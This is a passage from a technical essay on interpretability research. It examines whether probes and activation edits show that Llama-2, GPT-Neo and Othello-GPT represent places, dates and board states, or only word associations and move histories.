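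So the model has more than a set of unrelated country labels. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the unseen countries, the probes had put them in roughly the right direction but in the wrong place. They call this weak evidence, and concede that the model could have a hierarchy of labels that cut across borders. Labels for the Mediterranean, the Catholic world and olive-growing regions would be enough to put an unseen Italy near Spain and Greece, and a model can learn properties like these from word use. The errors on unseen countries also did not fall steadily with model size. They were 0.170, 0.156 and 0.164 for the three models, although overall accuracy rose each time.

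A related test trained the probe on all but one type of entity, such as natural landmarks, and then tested it on that type. For world places, the 70B model's error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the model does not represent latitude separately for cities and lakes. This does little to settle the dispute, because a Finnish lake and a Finnish town also share word associations.

### Maps from newspapers

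Researchers made maps from word counts long before language models of this size existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) sampled three to five million words from each of three American newspapers and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. They compressed the counts to 300 numbers per word, so that words from similar contexts got similar vectors even if they never appeared together. Then they measured the similarity between the vectors for every pair of 50 large US cities and used a scaling algorithm to arrange the cities in a plane, with similar cities close together.

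The resulting maps correlated with the real one at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The maps are weak, but the algorithm was given no coordinates, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's probes learned from thousands of labelled places. Louwerse and Zwaan explain the result by the principle that "cities that are located together are debated together". *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that such maps fix only the relative layout, which does not distinguish north from south.

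In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories from the activations of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For comparison they used Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words it occurs with across a large collection of text, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The probes' predictions were off by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average, and the language models did little better than Word2Vec overall. Liétard and colleagues suggest that text could carry this much geographic information through common phrases such as "the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö", mentions of towns alongside the name of their municipality, and articles that name several places hit by the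 same storm.

Llama-2 is far more accurate than that, but Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on their own lists, so their results don't show how much of its accuracy could come from word associations.

### A baseline with no processing

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran that comparison on two of the six lists, world places and historical figures, using the original split between training and test names. He represented each name by averaging the static vectors of its words, so no network processed the name and word order was lost. Across three standard sets of vectors, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

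To find out what information a probe might use, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are more similar to those of the names of places further in one direction. Names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those further west to "ucla" and "purdue" (American universities), and those further south to "dengue". Similarity to a single word correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45, although none of these words is itself a coordinate.

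An average of word vectors cannot tell which of several Springfields a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore added a baseline from Wikipedia2Vec, a method that assigns a static vector to each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it shares links with. The next table covers only the names that have such a vector, and every row uses the same 5,984 places and 4,707 people:

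| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
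| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors' R² is within sampling error of Llama-2's on dates and 0.11 lower on coordinates. The vectors in the two Wikipedia2Vec rows were trained on the same text with the same method, so most of the gain between them must come from identifying which place or person the name refers to.

Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favours the baseline in one respect, since each article vector already belongs to an identified entity, while Llama-2 has to infer from a few tokens which Springfield or which Henry is meant. The vectors and the places on the list also both come from Wikipedia. He offers the result as a proof that fixed associations can suffice once someone supplies the right referent, and does not claim that Llama-2 works this way.

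R² also overstates the baseline's accuracy on places. The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B in R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few cities placed on the wrong continent lower it as much as a great many small misses. Pythia must be placing typical names much more accurately but making some very large mistakes. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the article vectors'. Median error would matter more than R² to a reader who wanted to use the map.

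### Knowing the country or knowing the place

Barenholtz argues that most of Llama-2's advantage comes from coarse sorting. Differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude. Given only a place's country, a baseline that predicts the average position of that country's places in the training data therefore scores an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2. An R² of 0.9 does not show whether the model represents anything about where places lie within a country.

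Barenholtz then measured the ordering within countries by subtracting each country's average from both the predicted and true positions and correlating what remained. On the places GloVe covers, Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe scored 0.06 and 0.05. He did the same for historical figures within centuries, and no representation scored above 0.12 on the names GloVe covers. He takes this as the pattern that word associations would produce, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people of one century share events and vocabulary.

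But a noisy map would also order places poorly within countries, simply because its errors are large compared with the distances there. One can estimate how poorly. Let $w$ be the share of the variance that lies within groups, and suppose the probe's errors have nothing to do with group boundaries. For a least-squares probe the expected correlation within groups is then about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 w}{R^2 w + 1 - R^2}}$$

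Applying this to Barenholtz's figures gives:

| Representation | Year of death within centuries: expected / observed | Latitude within countries: expected / observed | Longitude within countries: expected / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 |

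For dates, the probes order people within a century almost exactly as well as a timeline with errors of the same size and no grouping by century would. The weak ordering is therefore no evidence that the models sort people into centuries. For places, the observed values fall well short of what an evenly noisy map would give. Here the coarse-sorting reading looks right, because the probes separate countries better than they separate places within them.

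Another experiment by Barenholtz complicates this. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country label. On the original measure, R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected when nearly all the variance lies between countries. But a new probe trained on what was left scored 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude at ordering places within their countries, much better than before. The first probe had made little use of this information because it contributed so little to the total error. So Llama-2's activations do contain information about a place's position within its country, and one direction for "further north in its country" works across many countries. That direction apparently differs from the one that separates northern countries from southern ones, whereas on a single map they would be the same.

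The list of US places supports the same conclusion. An oracle that knows only the country would score zero there, and Llama-2-7B scores 0.799. Barenholtz did not run the static baseline on this list. Some of that score must come from knowing the state, and an oracle for states might do very well, just as the country oracle does for the world. The same argument can be repeated with counties and then neighbourhoods, but eventually the labels become so fine that they amount to a map in a different format, as a full postal address does. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model has a similar mesh of reference points at several scales. The low scores for New York City suggest that any such mesh in Llama-2 is coarser than street level.

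### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz also extended the unseen-country test to continents. He trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each of the five in turn. Pooled over the five tests, every representation predicted both coordinates worse than always guessing the mean would. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors.

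A network with a perfect map of the world would also fail this test for longitude, so failure does not show that the map is missing. For example, a network could represent places on the equator exactly, as points $(\cos\lambda, \sin\lambda)$ on a circle, where $\lambda$ is longitude. If a linear probe is trained on places between 0° and 180° east, the best rule uses only the cosine. The sine is the same at equal distances on either side of 90°, so it does not help distinguish east from west over this range. When the probe is then tested on the Americas, a place at 100° west gets the same prediction as one at 100° east, because $\cos(-100°) = \cos(100°)$. The error is about 200 degrees. Llama-2's median error on the Americas was 152 degrees, and GloVe's was 142.

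Height above the plane of the equator increases steadily from the South Pole to the North Pole, so a linear rule for latitude should carry over to a continent the probe wasn't trained on. For Llama-2, the median error in latitude on such a continent was 6.5 degrees for Asia, but 27 for the Americas and 34 for Europe. If the model has a direction for latitude, a probe can't learn it from other continents and apply it to Europe.

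The results for dates were different. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left each out of training in turn. Llama-2 and Pythia kept a positive R², of 0.19 and 0.11, while GloVe fell to −0.11 and the article vectors to −0.27. With 1600 to 1814 left out, a probe that always guessed the mean of the remaining dates would miss by about 300 years. Llama-2's median error was 97 years, and GloVe's was 183. The article vectors had nearly matched Llama-2 on a random split but did worst of all on the left-out periods. This is the clearest sign in his data that the transformers contain some information about time that the static vectors lack. Barenholtz concludes that nothing he tested generalises well, which is fair given the absolute scores. Both transformers scored low, and the largest model he tested has 7 billion parameters.

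### How co-occurrence takes the shape of a map

The baseline shows that word associations carry geographic information, but it doesn't explain why that information can be recovered with a weighted sum. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive this property from one assumption about text.

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their overall frequencies. The association between the two words is approximately

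$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

which is positive if they occur together more often than chance and negative if less often. Static embedding methods, to a good approximation, look for vectors whose inner products reproduce this table of associations, and build them from its strongest eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the words that comes out unchanged, apart from its size, when one multiplies it by the table.

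The assumption is that for place names, or for words that stand for times, association depends only on distance:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, C(|x_i - x_j|)$$

where $x_i$ is the position of place $i$ and $C$ some function, typically one that falls with distance. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both places by the same amount leaves their association unchanged.

A toy case is enough to see a map appear. Three towns lie along a road at positions −1, 0 and 1. Give each town an association of 1 with itself, and halve the association with every step along the road. Then

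$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac34 \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern (−1, 0, 1) is an eigenvector, so one component of the towns' vectors is proportional to their positions. The table contained only associations. (The pattern (1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector too, which is why maps made purely from text can come out mirrored.)

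With many evenly spaced places the eigenvectors become waves. If association falls off exponentially with distance, on a scale $\sigma$, the wave with wavenumber $k$ has amplitude

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k^2}}$$

so slow waves, which change gradually from one end of the map to the other, are the strongest. A linear probe can add up waves to approximate the straight line $x$, as a Fourier series does. Karkada and colleagues prove, for a regular grid that wraps around, that the best probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of components it can use and $D$ is 1 for time and 2 for geography. This also makes the failures on unseen continents less surprising. The weights that make several waves add up to a straight line over four continents need not do so over the fifth.

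The evidence for time is good. In the English Wikipedia, the association between two months, or between two years, follows the assumed form closely, and the vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 trace the predicted curves. The evidence for geography is more qualitative. Karkada and colleagues computed the strongest patterns that a table based only on distance would give for the 48 contiguous US states. These look similar to the patterns in word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, but the researchers chose the theoretical table's two parameters by eye. They also set aside Gemma's strongest pattern because it separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

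When Karkada and colleagues erased all the associations between pairs of months and recomputed the vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" also vary with the season, and each month's associations with them were enough to recover its position. Associations with the names of numbers, which have no season, were not enough. The researchers expect geography to work in the same way, with thousands of words that vary by region preserving the map. If so, a language model's map would not need to depend on how often "Ohio" appears next to "Indiana".

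The proofs concern static embeddings and don't account for how a language model adjusts to context. Gemma's activations show many of the same shapes, but its representation of "May" lies off the circle of months when the word appears alone and moves onto it when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

### Explained away, or explained

People who think Llama-2 represents only patterns of word use can cite this account because it derives the map from word counts. People who think it represents places can cite it too, because the $x_i$ in the equation are real positions. The association between Copenhagen and Malmö, for example, is high because a bridge crosses the strait between them. On this second view, the derivation describes how geography gets into the model through text, and this is no more evidence against the model representing places than an account of how light carries geography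 to the eye is evidence against people seeing places.

The second reading seems right about the origin of the information. People learn much of their geography from text too. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) concludes that human cognitive maps can come from statistical patterns in language, from perception, or from both, and a person's beliefs about Malmö are still about Malmö if they came from newspapers. But this comparison takes for granted that the person has beliefs about Malmö, and whether the model does is in dispute. The same study found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Learning a layout from text therefore works equally well for a fictional place, provided its author was consistent about distances, so it cannot by itself make an internal state represent a real one.

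The phrase "patterns of word use" also conflates two claims. The first, that the model acquired the state from co-occurrence, is very plausible. The second, that the state represents co-occurrence, does not follow, and Barenholtz does not assert it. He concludes only that decoding cannot distinguish a representation of a property from information already available in fixed associations. One could accept all his numbers and still decide that GloVe represents geography, though crudely. This is hard to believe because a table of GloVe vectors does not use latitude for anything. Harding's criteria would exclude it for that reason, and whether Llama-2 does any better on use depends on experiments that change its activations, such as the ones Gurnee and Tegmark ran on single neurons.

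The two readings do differ on whether some vectors are errors. In the word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues trained, the curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years together. The vectors for the war years are slightly wrong if position along the curve represents the date, but correct if it represents which years people write about together. As with the frog, choosing between the readings requires some account of what the state is for.

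### What decoding is worth here

Location and date are decodable, so the first step of the inference holds. A weighted sum of Llama-2-7B's activations locates half of the well-known places in the test set to within about 760 km and dates half of the historical figures to within 84 years. In 2021 the available models missed cities by thousands of kilometres on average, so this result showed something new about what training on text can produce.

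The headline scores are very weak evidence for coordinates over word associations, because both hypotheses predict high scores whenever the test names come from the same countries and centuries as the training names. The results that help distinguish the two are smaller, and they conflict. The results on position within countries and on dates in unseen periods favour something beyond what static vectors hold. The mismatch between "north" within a country and "north" across countries, and the failure on latitude in Europe, are evidence against a single coordinate system. Of these tests, only the unseen-country test covered models larger than Llama-2-7B, and size made no clear difference to its results.

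Better data could separate the candidates, as in Othello. Barenholtz suggests using items whose described location differs from what one would expect from their names and neighbouring words. One test could use an invented town. "The town lies north of Lima" and "Lima lies north of the town" contain the same words, so any average of static vectors gives the same prediction for both. If a probe trained on real places read the town's name at the end of each sentence and put it on the correct side of Lima, fixed word associations could not explain the difference.

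## What changing the activations shows

The second step of the inference is that changing the activations along the decoded direction changes the output the way a change in the variable would. Researchers have tested this for Othello and for places and dates, and the results for Othello are much clearer.

### Editing one disc

Li and colleagues moved the activations in small steps along the probe's gradient, and only at the latest move, because the network predicts the next move from there. A change at a single layer did not last. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4, and the next layer flipped it back. That layer's attention heads still draw on the activations at earlier moves, which the edit left unchanged. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the disc was no longer flipped back.

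The edit worked best when it started at the fourth layer and was repeated at every later one. Starting earlier interferes with layers that don't yet represent the board reliably, and starting much later leaves too few layers to compute the new moves.

To score an edit, they compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If there are eight legal moves, they take the network's eight most probable moves and count the illegal ones among them (false positives) plus the legal moves that are missing (false negatives). Every mistake counts twice because each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so one wrong move in eight gives an error of 2.

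The baseline compares the unedited network's predictions with the altered board. It is only about 2.7 because altering one disc changes the legal moves by about two squares on average.

Li and colleagues' edits reduced the average error from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that it cannot. The network cannot have memorised what follows an unreachable board, so it probably works out legal moves from the states of individual squares, even in combinations that never occurred in training.

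Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition at each layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\, p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the linear probe's direction for the label $d$ ("mine", "theirs" or "empty") on the chosen square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. They also tried erasing a disc by pushing towards "empty". Their table gives the average error over 1,000 cases:

| Edit | No intervention | Gradient steps, non-linear probe | Adding a linear direction |
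|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.10 over 1,000 cases amounts to 50 wrong moves, so the predictions matched the altered board exactly in at least 950 cases. For erasing, they matched in at least 990. The method also worked in end games and, less precisely, with a direction for discs that have just flipped.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information written by earlier ones, or that the network may compensate for the edits, as larger language models sometimes do.

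Li and colleagues also used their edits to find out which squares a prediction depends on. They picked a predicted move, altered each disc in turn, and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move would flip several discs in a line, only the first mattered. This follows from the rules, because if the second of two flanked discs changes sides, it can flank the first, and the move stays legal. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to reproduce this detail.

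### Removing the directions

These edits replace one state of a square with another. A different test is to remove the information altogether, and Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) carried out part of it in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a linear probe for each square on activations after the fifth layer, and it reached 99.4% accuracy. A probe with three labels depends only on the differences between its three scores, so two directions contain everything it uses. They set the components of the activations along those two directions to zero and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was 33%, which they describe as no better than random. They conclude that the network has only one representation of the board.

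The result supports only the narrower claim that the layer holds no second linear copy of a square's state, because the experiment did not include retraining a non-linear probe. The figure is also oddly low. Always answering "empty" would get about 47% of squares right, unless the score gives the three labels equal weight. Even with equal weights, the figure seems low, because the remaining 510 dimensions should still show how far the game has gone, and so how likely a square is to be empty.

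Harding's test for use would also require measuring the network's moves, but Singh and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the new probe. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of the Othello research, lists removing the board state as a missing experiment. The gap matters less because replacement edits already show that the network's predictions depend on these directions. Removing them could show how well the network predicts legal moves without them.

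### Neurons for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons in Llama-2 that line up with the directions their probes had found, rather than moving the activations along those directions. A neuron reads the activation through one set of weights and adds to it through another, and they searched for neurons in which either set pointed nearly the same way as the probe's direction. They found several whose input closely follows the location or date of whatever is being named. The model formed these neurons by learning to predict text, without labels for place or time, so they are better evidence than the probe alone that the direction has a role in the computation.

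One neuron in the nineteenth layer of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model a title, its creator and the words "was written in 19", so that the next token would be the digit for the decade. They then fixed the neuron at one value on every token, and repeated this for a range of values. Changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book.

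In a second experiment, they set one neuron at a time to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten tokens for which the model's prediction worsened most. For one space neuron, seven of the ten were codes for tropical climates, such as "Aw" for savanna. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, which means the probability of the correct code fell to about an eighth of its previous value. For another space neuron, most of the ten were the word "Europe" or the start of a phrase such as "Southern Europe". The time neuron from the decade experiment mattered most for words in the titles of albums and songs, and only two of its ten tokens were digits of a year.

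These lists can be read in two ways. A neuron that represents release dates could help the model predict titles, because knowing that a single came out in 1993 makes it easier to name the album it came from. But a neuron that responds to talk of pop records would also help with titles, and it could correlate with release dates because such talk has changed over the decades. Likewise, a neuron that responds to tropical climates will track latitude fairly well. The lists contain only the ten worst cases for each neuron, so they do not show how much the neuron affects predictions in other kinds of text.

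### Moving cities towards and away from the truth

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to the Othello method. They trained probes on two language models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), to predict the coordinates of cities. They then used the probe's gradient to change a city's activation so that its decoded position moved closer to the true one or further from it.

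In their first test, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the language model's last layer. The classifier became more accurate when they moved the activation at an earlier layer towards the city's true coordinates, and less accurate when they moved it away. Random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but it still answered Japan. So the edit still affects the last layer and shifts the scores in a geographically sensible direction, but this test does not show whether the language model itself would use the altered information.

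The second test, on GPT-Neo alone, addressed this. Chen and colleagues gave the model a prompt that named a city and ended with "is located in the country of", and altered the activation at the last token of the city's name, at the twelfth of the model's 24 layers. Accuracy fell by 0.496, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from the true coordinates, and rose by 0.0018 after 80 steps towards them.

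Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates helped little because the model was already close to the best it could do. Their own figures make this hard to accept. If accuracy fell by 0.496 to near zero, it started at about 50%, so the model got about half the cities wrong. Correcting the decoded coordinates brought a net gain of about one correct answer for every 280 it had been getting wrong.

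This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, and correcting the state barely improved the output. Perhaps the decoded coordinates were already roughly right for many of the cities the model got wrong, so its mistakes arose elsewhere. Or the model may hardly use this direction to name a country.

The collapse in the other direction is weaker evidence than its size suggests. With a squared-error loss, one of the two that Chen and colleagues used, the gradient grows with the error, so steps away from the truth get longer while steps towards it get shorter. Eighty steps away could take the activation far outside the range the model normally produces, and almost any change that large would ruin the answer. Chen and colleagues report a comparison with random noise for the classifier, but not for the model's own answers. It would also help to know which countries the model named after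 the edit, because if they lay near the new decoded position, the collapse would be good evidence that the model uses location.

### Could the edit work by a side route?

An edit may also change the output in just the right way without acting on the state that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. Given a number $x$, it computes

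$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so the output always equals the input. The third unit carries the signal. The first also tracks the input, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose we run this network on 1 and then on 5, and copy the second run's value along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ into the first run, leaving everything else unchanged. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. The difference between the inputs comes from the first unit, but it reaches the output through the second, which does nothing in a normal run. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries the input.

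Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model reads a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a bottle of milk, and must supply the name "Mary". They searched one layer's neurons for a direction that would make the model favour "John" when they copied its value from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. The best direction closed 46.7% of the gap between the two names' scores. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, it closed only 13.5%. Copying the values of all the layer's neurons widened the gap by 8%, so the layer as a whole does not seem to pass on the order of the names.

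A direction in the main activation, which each layer passes to the next, did much better, closing 140.7% of the gap, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. It still closed 127.5% after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to the main activation are less prone to the problem.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that such directions are facts about how the network can compute. Activations normally vary in ways that later layers cannot read, so most directions will have an unreadable part. They also note that the edit to the layer's neurons changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues' paper defends the softer measure by arguing that several components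 often share a task, so one can matter without changing the answer on its own.

Wu and colleagues also apply the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, the one that carries the signal. They get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, and conclude that the test would reject even a faithful direction. But the output is low only because they didn't rescale the vector that remains after the removal, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying a value along a direction requires a vector of length one, and with the vector rescaled the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction in this small network affects the output. The toy example therefore can't show whether the removal test detects a side route, although it does show that one is possible.

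The worry seems minor for Othello. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that changes the output, and such a search favours directions with a dormant part. Nanda and colleagues took their direction from a probe trained only to decode the board. In the toy network, a probe trained with a penalty on large weights would give the second unit no weight, because that unit never varies. Nanda and colleagues also edit the main activation, though a push of size $\alpha$ could still move the activation outside its normal range.

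The correct output is also much harder to produce by accident in Othello than in the task with two names, where a side route only has to swap one name for the other. In Othello, a side route would have to produce the correct set of legal moves for a thousand different boards, and those moves depend on the discs around the edited square. Any route that did this would itself be processing the board.

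The retraining test helps rule out a related possibility, that the original probe found a copy of the board the network doesn't use, while the network used another copy in the same activation. The new probe should have found that other copy, at least if it was linear. The test cannot detect a dormant direction, because such a direction carries no information for a probe to find.

Another experiment by Singh and colleagues avoids the problem by removing what neurons normally contribute. They identified neurons that respond when a particular line of discs makes a square legal, and set those neurons to zero. For squares outside the central four-by-four block, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that line made it legal, compared with 0.8% where a different line did. The network therefore normally uses these patterns, but other parts of it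 must also contribute, because the move's probability usually stays above that threshold without the neurons.

The language-model experiments are more open to the objection that they push activations outside their normal range. Holding a time neuron at chosen values may do this, and moving an activation many steps away from a city's true coordinates very likely does. Setting a neuron to zero is safer because it only removes the neuron's contribution, but the words affected in that experiment look the least like coordinates and dates.

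The gap between the Othello and language-model results may partly come from the methods. Li and colleagues had to repeat their edit across several layers because the network undid an edit made at only one. Chen and colleagues edited GPT-Neo at one layer and one token, so later layers could still read the unedited tokens of the city's name. Repeating the edit at every later layer might have a larger effect, perhaps enough to make the model place Tokyo in Argentina. So far, the Othello edits control the output almost completely, while the best result for dates comes from one neuron and three titles. The targeted edit to a city did not change even the classifier's answer.

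### One edit, several descriptions

If a network never used a decoded variable, changing the activations along that variable's direction would not change the output. A successful edit therefore shows that the network uses the variable, unless the edit affected the output in some other way. In Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer networks, probes could read the board but edits to it did not change the predictions to match, so a decodable but unused variable is a real possibility.

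Showing that a variable affects behavior does not settle what it represents. If an experimenter stimulated the state in the frog's visual system directly and the frog snapped at empty air, the state would evidently drive the snap. But we would expect the same result under every candidate account of what the state represents, so the experiment could not show which one is correct.

Similarly, in Othello-GPT, edits using the labels "black" and "white" worked almost as well as edits using "mine" and "theirs", because on any turn both pairs of labels describe the same changes. Researchers therefore could not tell from the success of the "black" and "white" edits that "mine" and "theirs" would fit the network's directions better.

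An edit can rule out a rival interpretation only if that interpretation predicts a different output. Nanda and colleagues' edits, which add a direction to the activations, test whether that direction represents colour. Adding the direction for "mine" should turn a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn, while a direction for "black" should turn it black on both. The same direction worked throughout, so it does not represent colour, provided the test positions included both players' turns. The edits don't rule out the interpretation based on odd and even positions in the move list, because it predicts the same results as "belongs to the next player" unless someone has passed. They also don't show whether the model represents the board or the list of legal moves, since flipping a disc changes both.

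For places and dates, changing the activations would mostly have the same effect on the output whether the model represents the places and dates themselves or the language associated with them. Changing a neuron would shift the predicted decade whether the neuron represented the date or the kind of language associated with each decade. Even if an edit made GPT-Neo place Tokyo in Argentina, it could have done so by replacing Tokyo's word associations with those of Buenos Aires.

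A better test would change the activations to move a town gradually north within its own country, and ask the model whether the town is north or south of a neighbouring one. The test could use the direction Barenholtz found for position within a country, which works across many countries. If, for many pairs of towns, the answer changed just as the town's decoded latitude passed its neighbour's, a coordinate would explain this much better than a set of associations, which gives no reason to expect a change at that point.

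## Board, move history or legal moves

Several interpretations of what Othello-GPT's internal states represent predict the same probe scores and the same response to an edit. A state that tracks whether a square is empty could equally be recording that nobody has played there. Even if a state tracks the whole board, the network might use it only to determine which moves are legal.

### Empty or not yet played

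Nanda and colleagues looked into how Othello-GPT computes the direction that their probe labels "empty". Attention heads in the first layer copy information about each move to later positions. To find out what a head $h$ copies for a move $m$, they multiplied the vector of the move's token, $E_m$, by the head's two weight matrices:

$$\text{PLAYED}_h(m) = E_m V_h O_h$$

Nanda and colleagues then compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square by cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, so the "empty" direction is close to the reverse of the signal that someone has played on the square. They describe it as encoding "not played".

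The network needs very little processing to distinguish empty from occupied squares. The probe's accuracy on this task is 76.8% before the first attention heads run and 98.9% immediately after.

On the 60 playable squares, "empty" and "not yet played" are true in the same cases, because discs never leave the board. They differ only on the four centre squares, which are never empty and never played on. If the model represents "empty", its state for a centre square should sit at the occupied end from the first move, whereas if it represents "not yet played", that state should sit at the unplayed end for the whole game. An ordinary probe can't test this because its label for a centre square would never vary, so it could score perfectly by always giving the same answer.

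The factored probe of Lee and colleagues could avoid the problem, because it has a separate vector for each square but a shared component for occupied against empty. One could fit that component on the 60 playable squares, fit the centre squares' vectors only on who owns the disc, and then read the shared component at a centre square. The result might still be inconclusive. The centre squares are always occupied, and a network doesn't need to store a fact that never changes, so the reading could fall halfway between occupied and empty.

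Pushing the activations towards "empty" to erase a disc almost always made the model's predictions fit a board without that disc. This is expected if the activations represent "empty", since an empty square breaks any line of discs through it and may become playable again. It is also expected if they represent "not yet played", because every unplayed square outside the centre was empty in training, so later layers should respond in the same way.

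A stronger version of the "not yet played" reading does make a different prediction, because if nobody had played on E6, the discs which that move flipped would have kept their earlier colour. Nanda and colleagues found that the edited network's predictions instead matched a board with only the E6 disc missing. So later layers do not seem to recompute the whole board from the edited state, as if it were an entry in a game record. The edit may come too late for that, since attention can still draw on flips the network computed at earlier moves.

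In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on several variants of Othello. In one variant, DelFlank, flanked discs come off the board instead of changing colour, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. A square can therefore be played on, emptied and played on again, so a list of the squares that have been played no longer shows which are occupied. Linear probes still recovered "mine", "theirs" and "empty" accurately. In a network trained on both games, directions fitted on ordinary Othello steered the predictions on DelFlank boards nearly as well as directions fitted on DelFlank itself.

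In that network, "empty" describes the state better than "not yet played", which would be wrong for every emptied square. The steering result pools edits that erase discs with edits that change their owner, which makes it less specific. It also provides little evidence about Othello-GPT, whose training never rewarded it for distinguishing vacant squares from unplayed ones.

Whether Othello-GPT's state represents the board or the move history would affect when that state is mistaken. Suppose someone secretly lifts a disc off the board between moves. The transcript doesn't change, so the state doesn't either. If the state represents the square as occupied, it is now wrong, but if it represents the square as played, it is still right. The network computes the same thing either way, so neither probes nor edits can settle which it represents in this case.

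### Flipped discs

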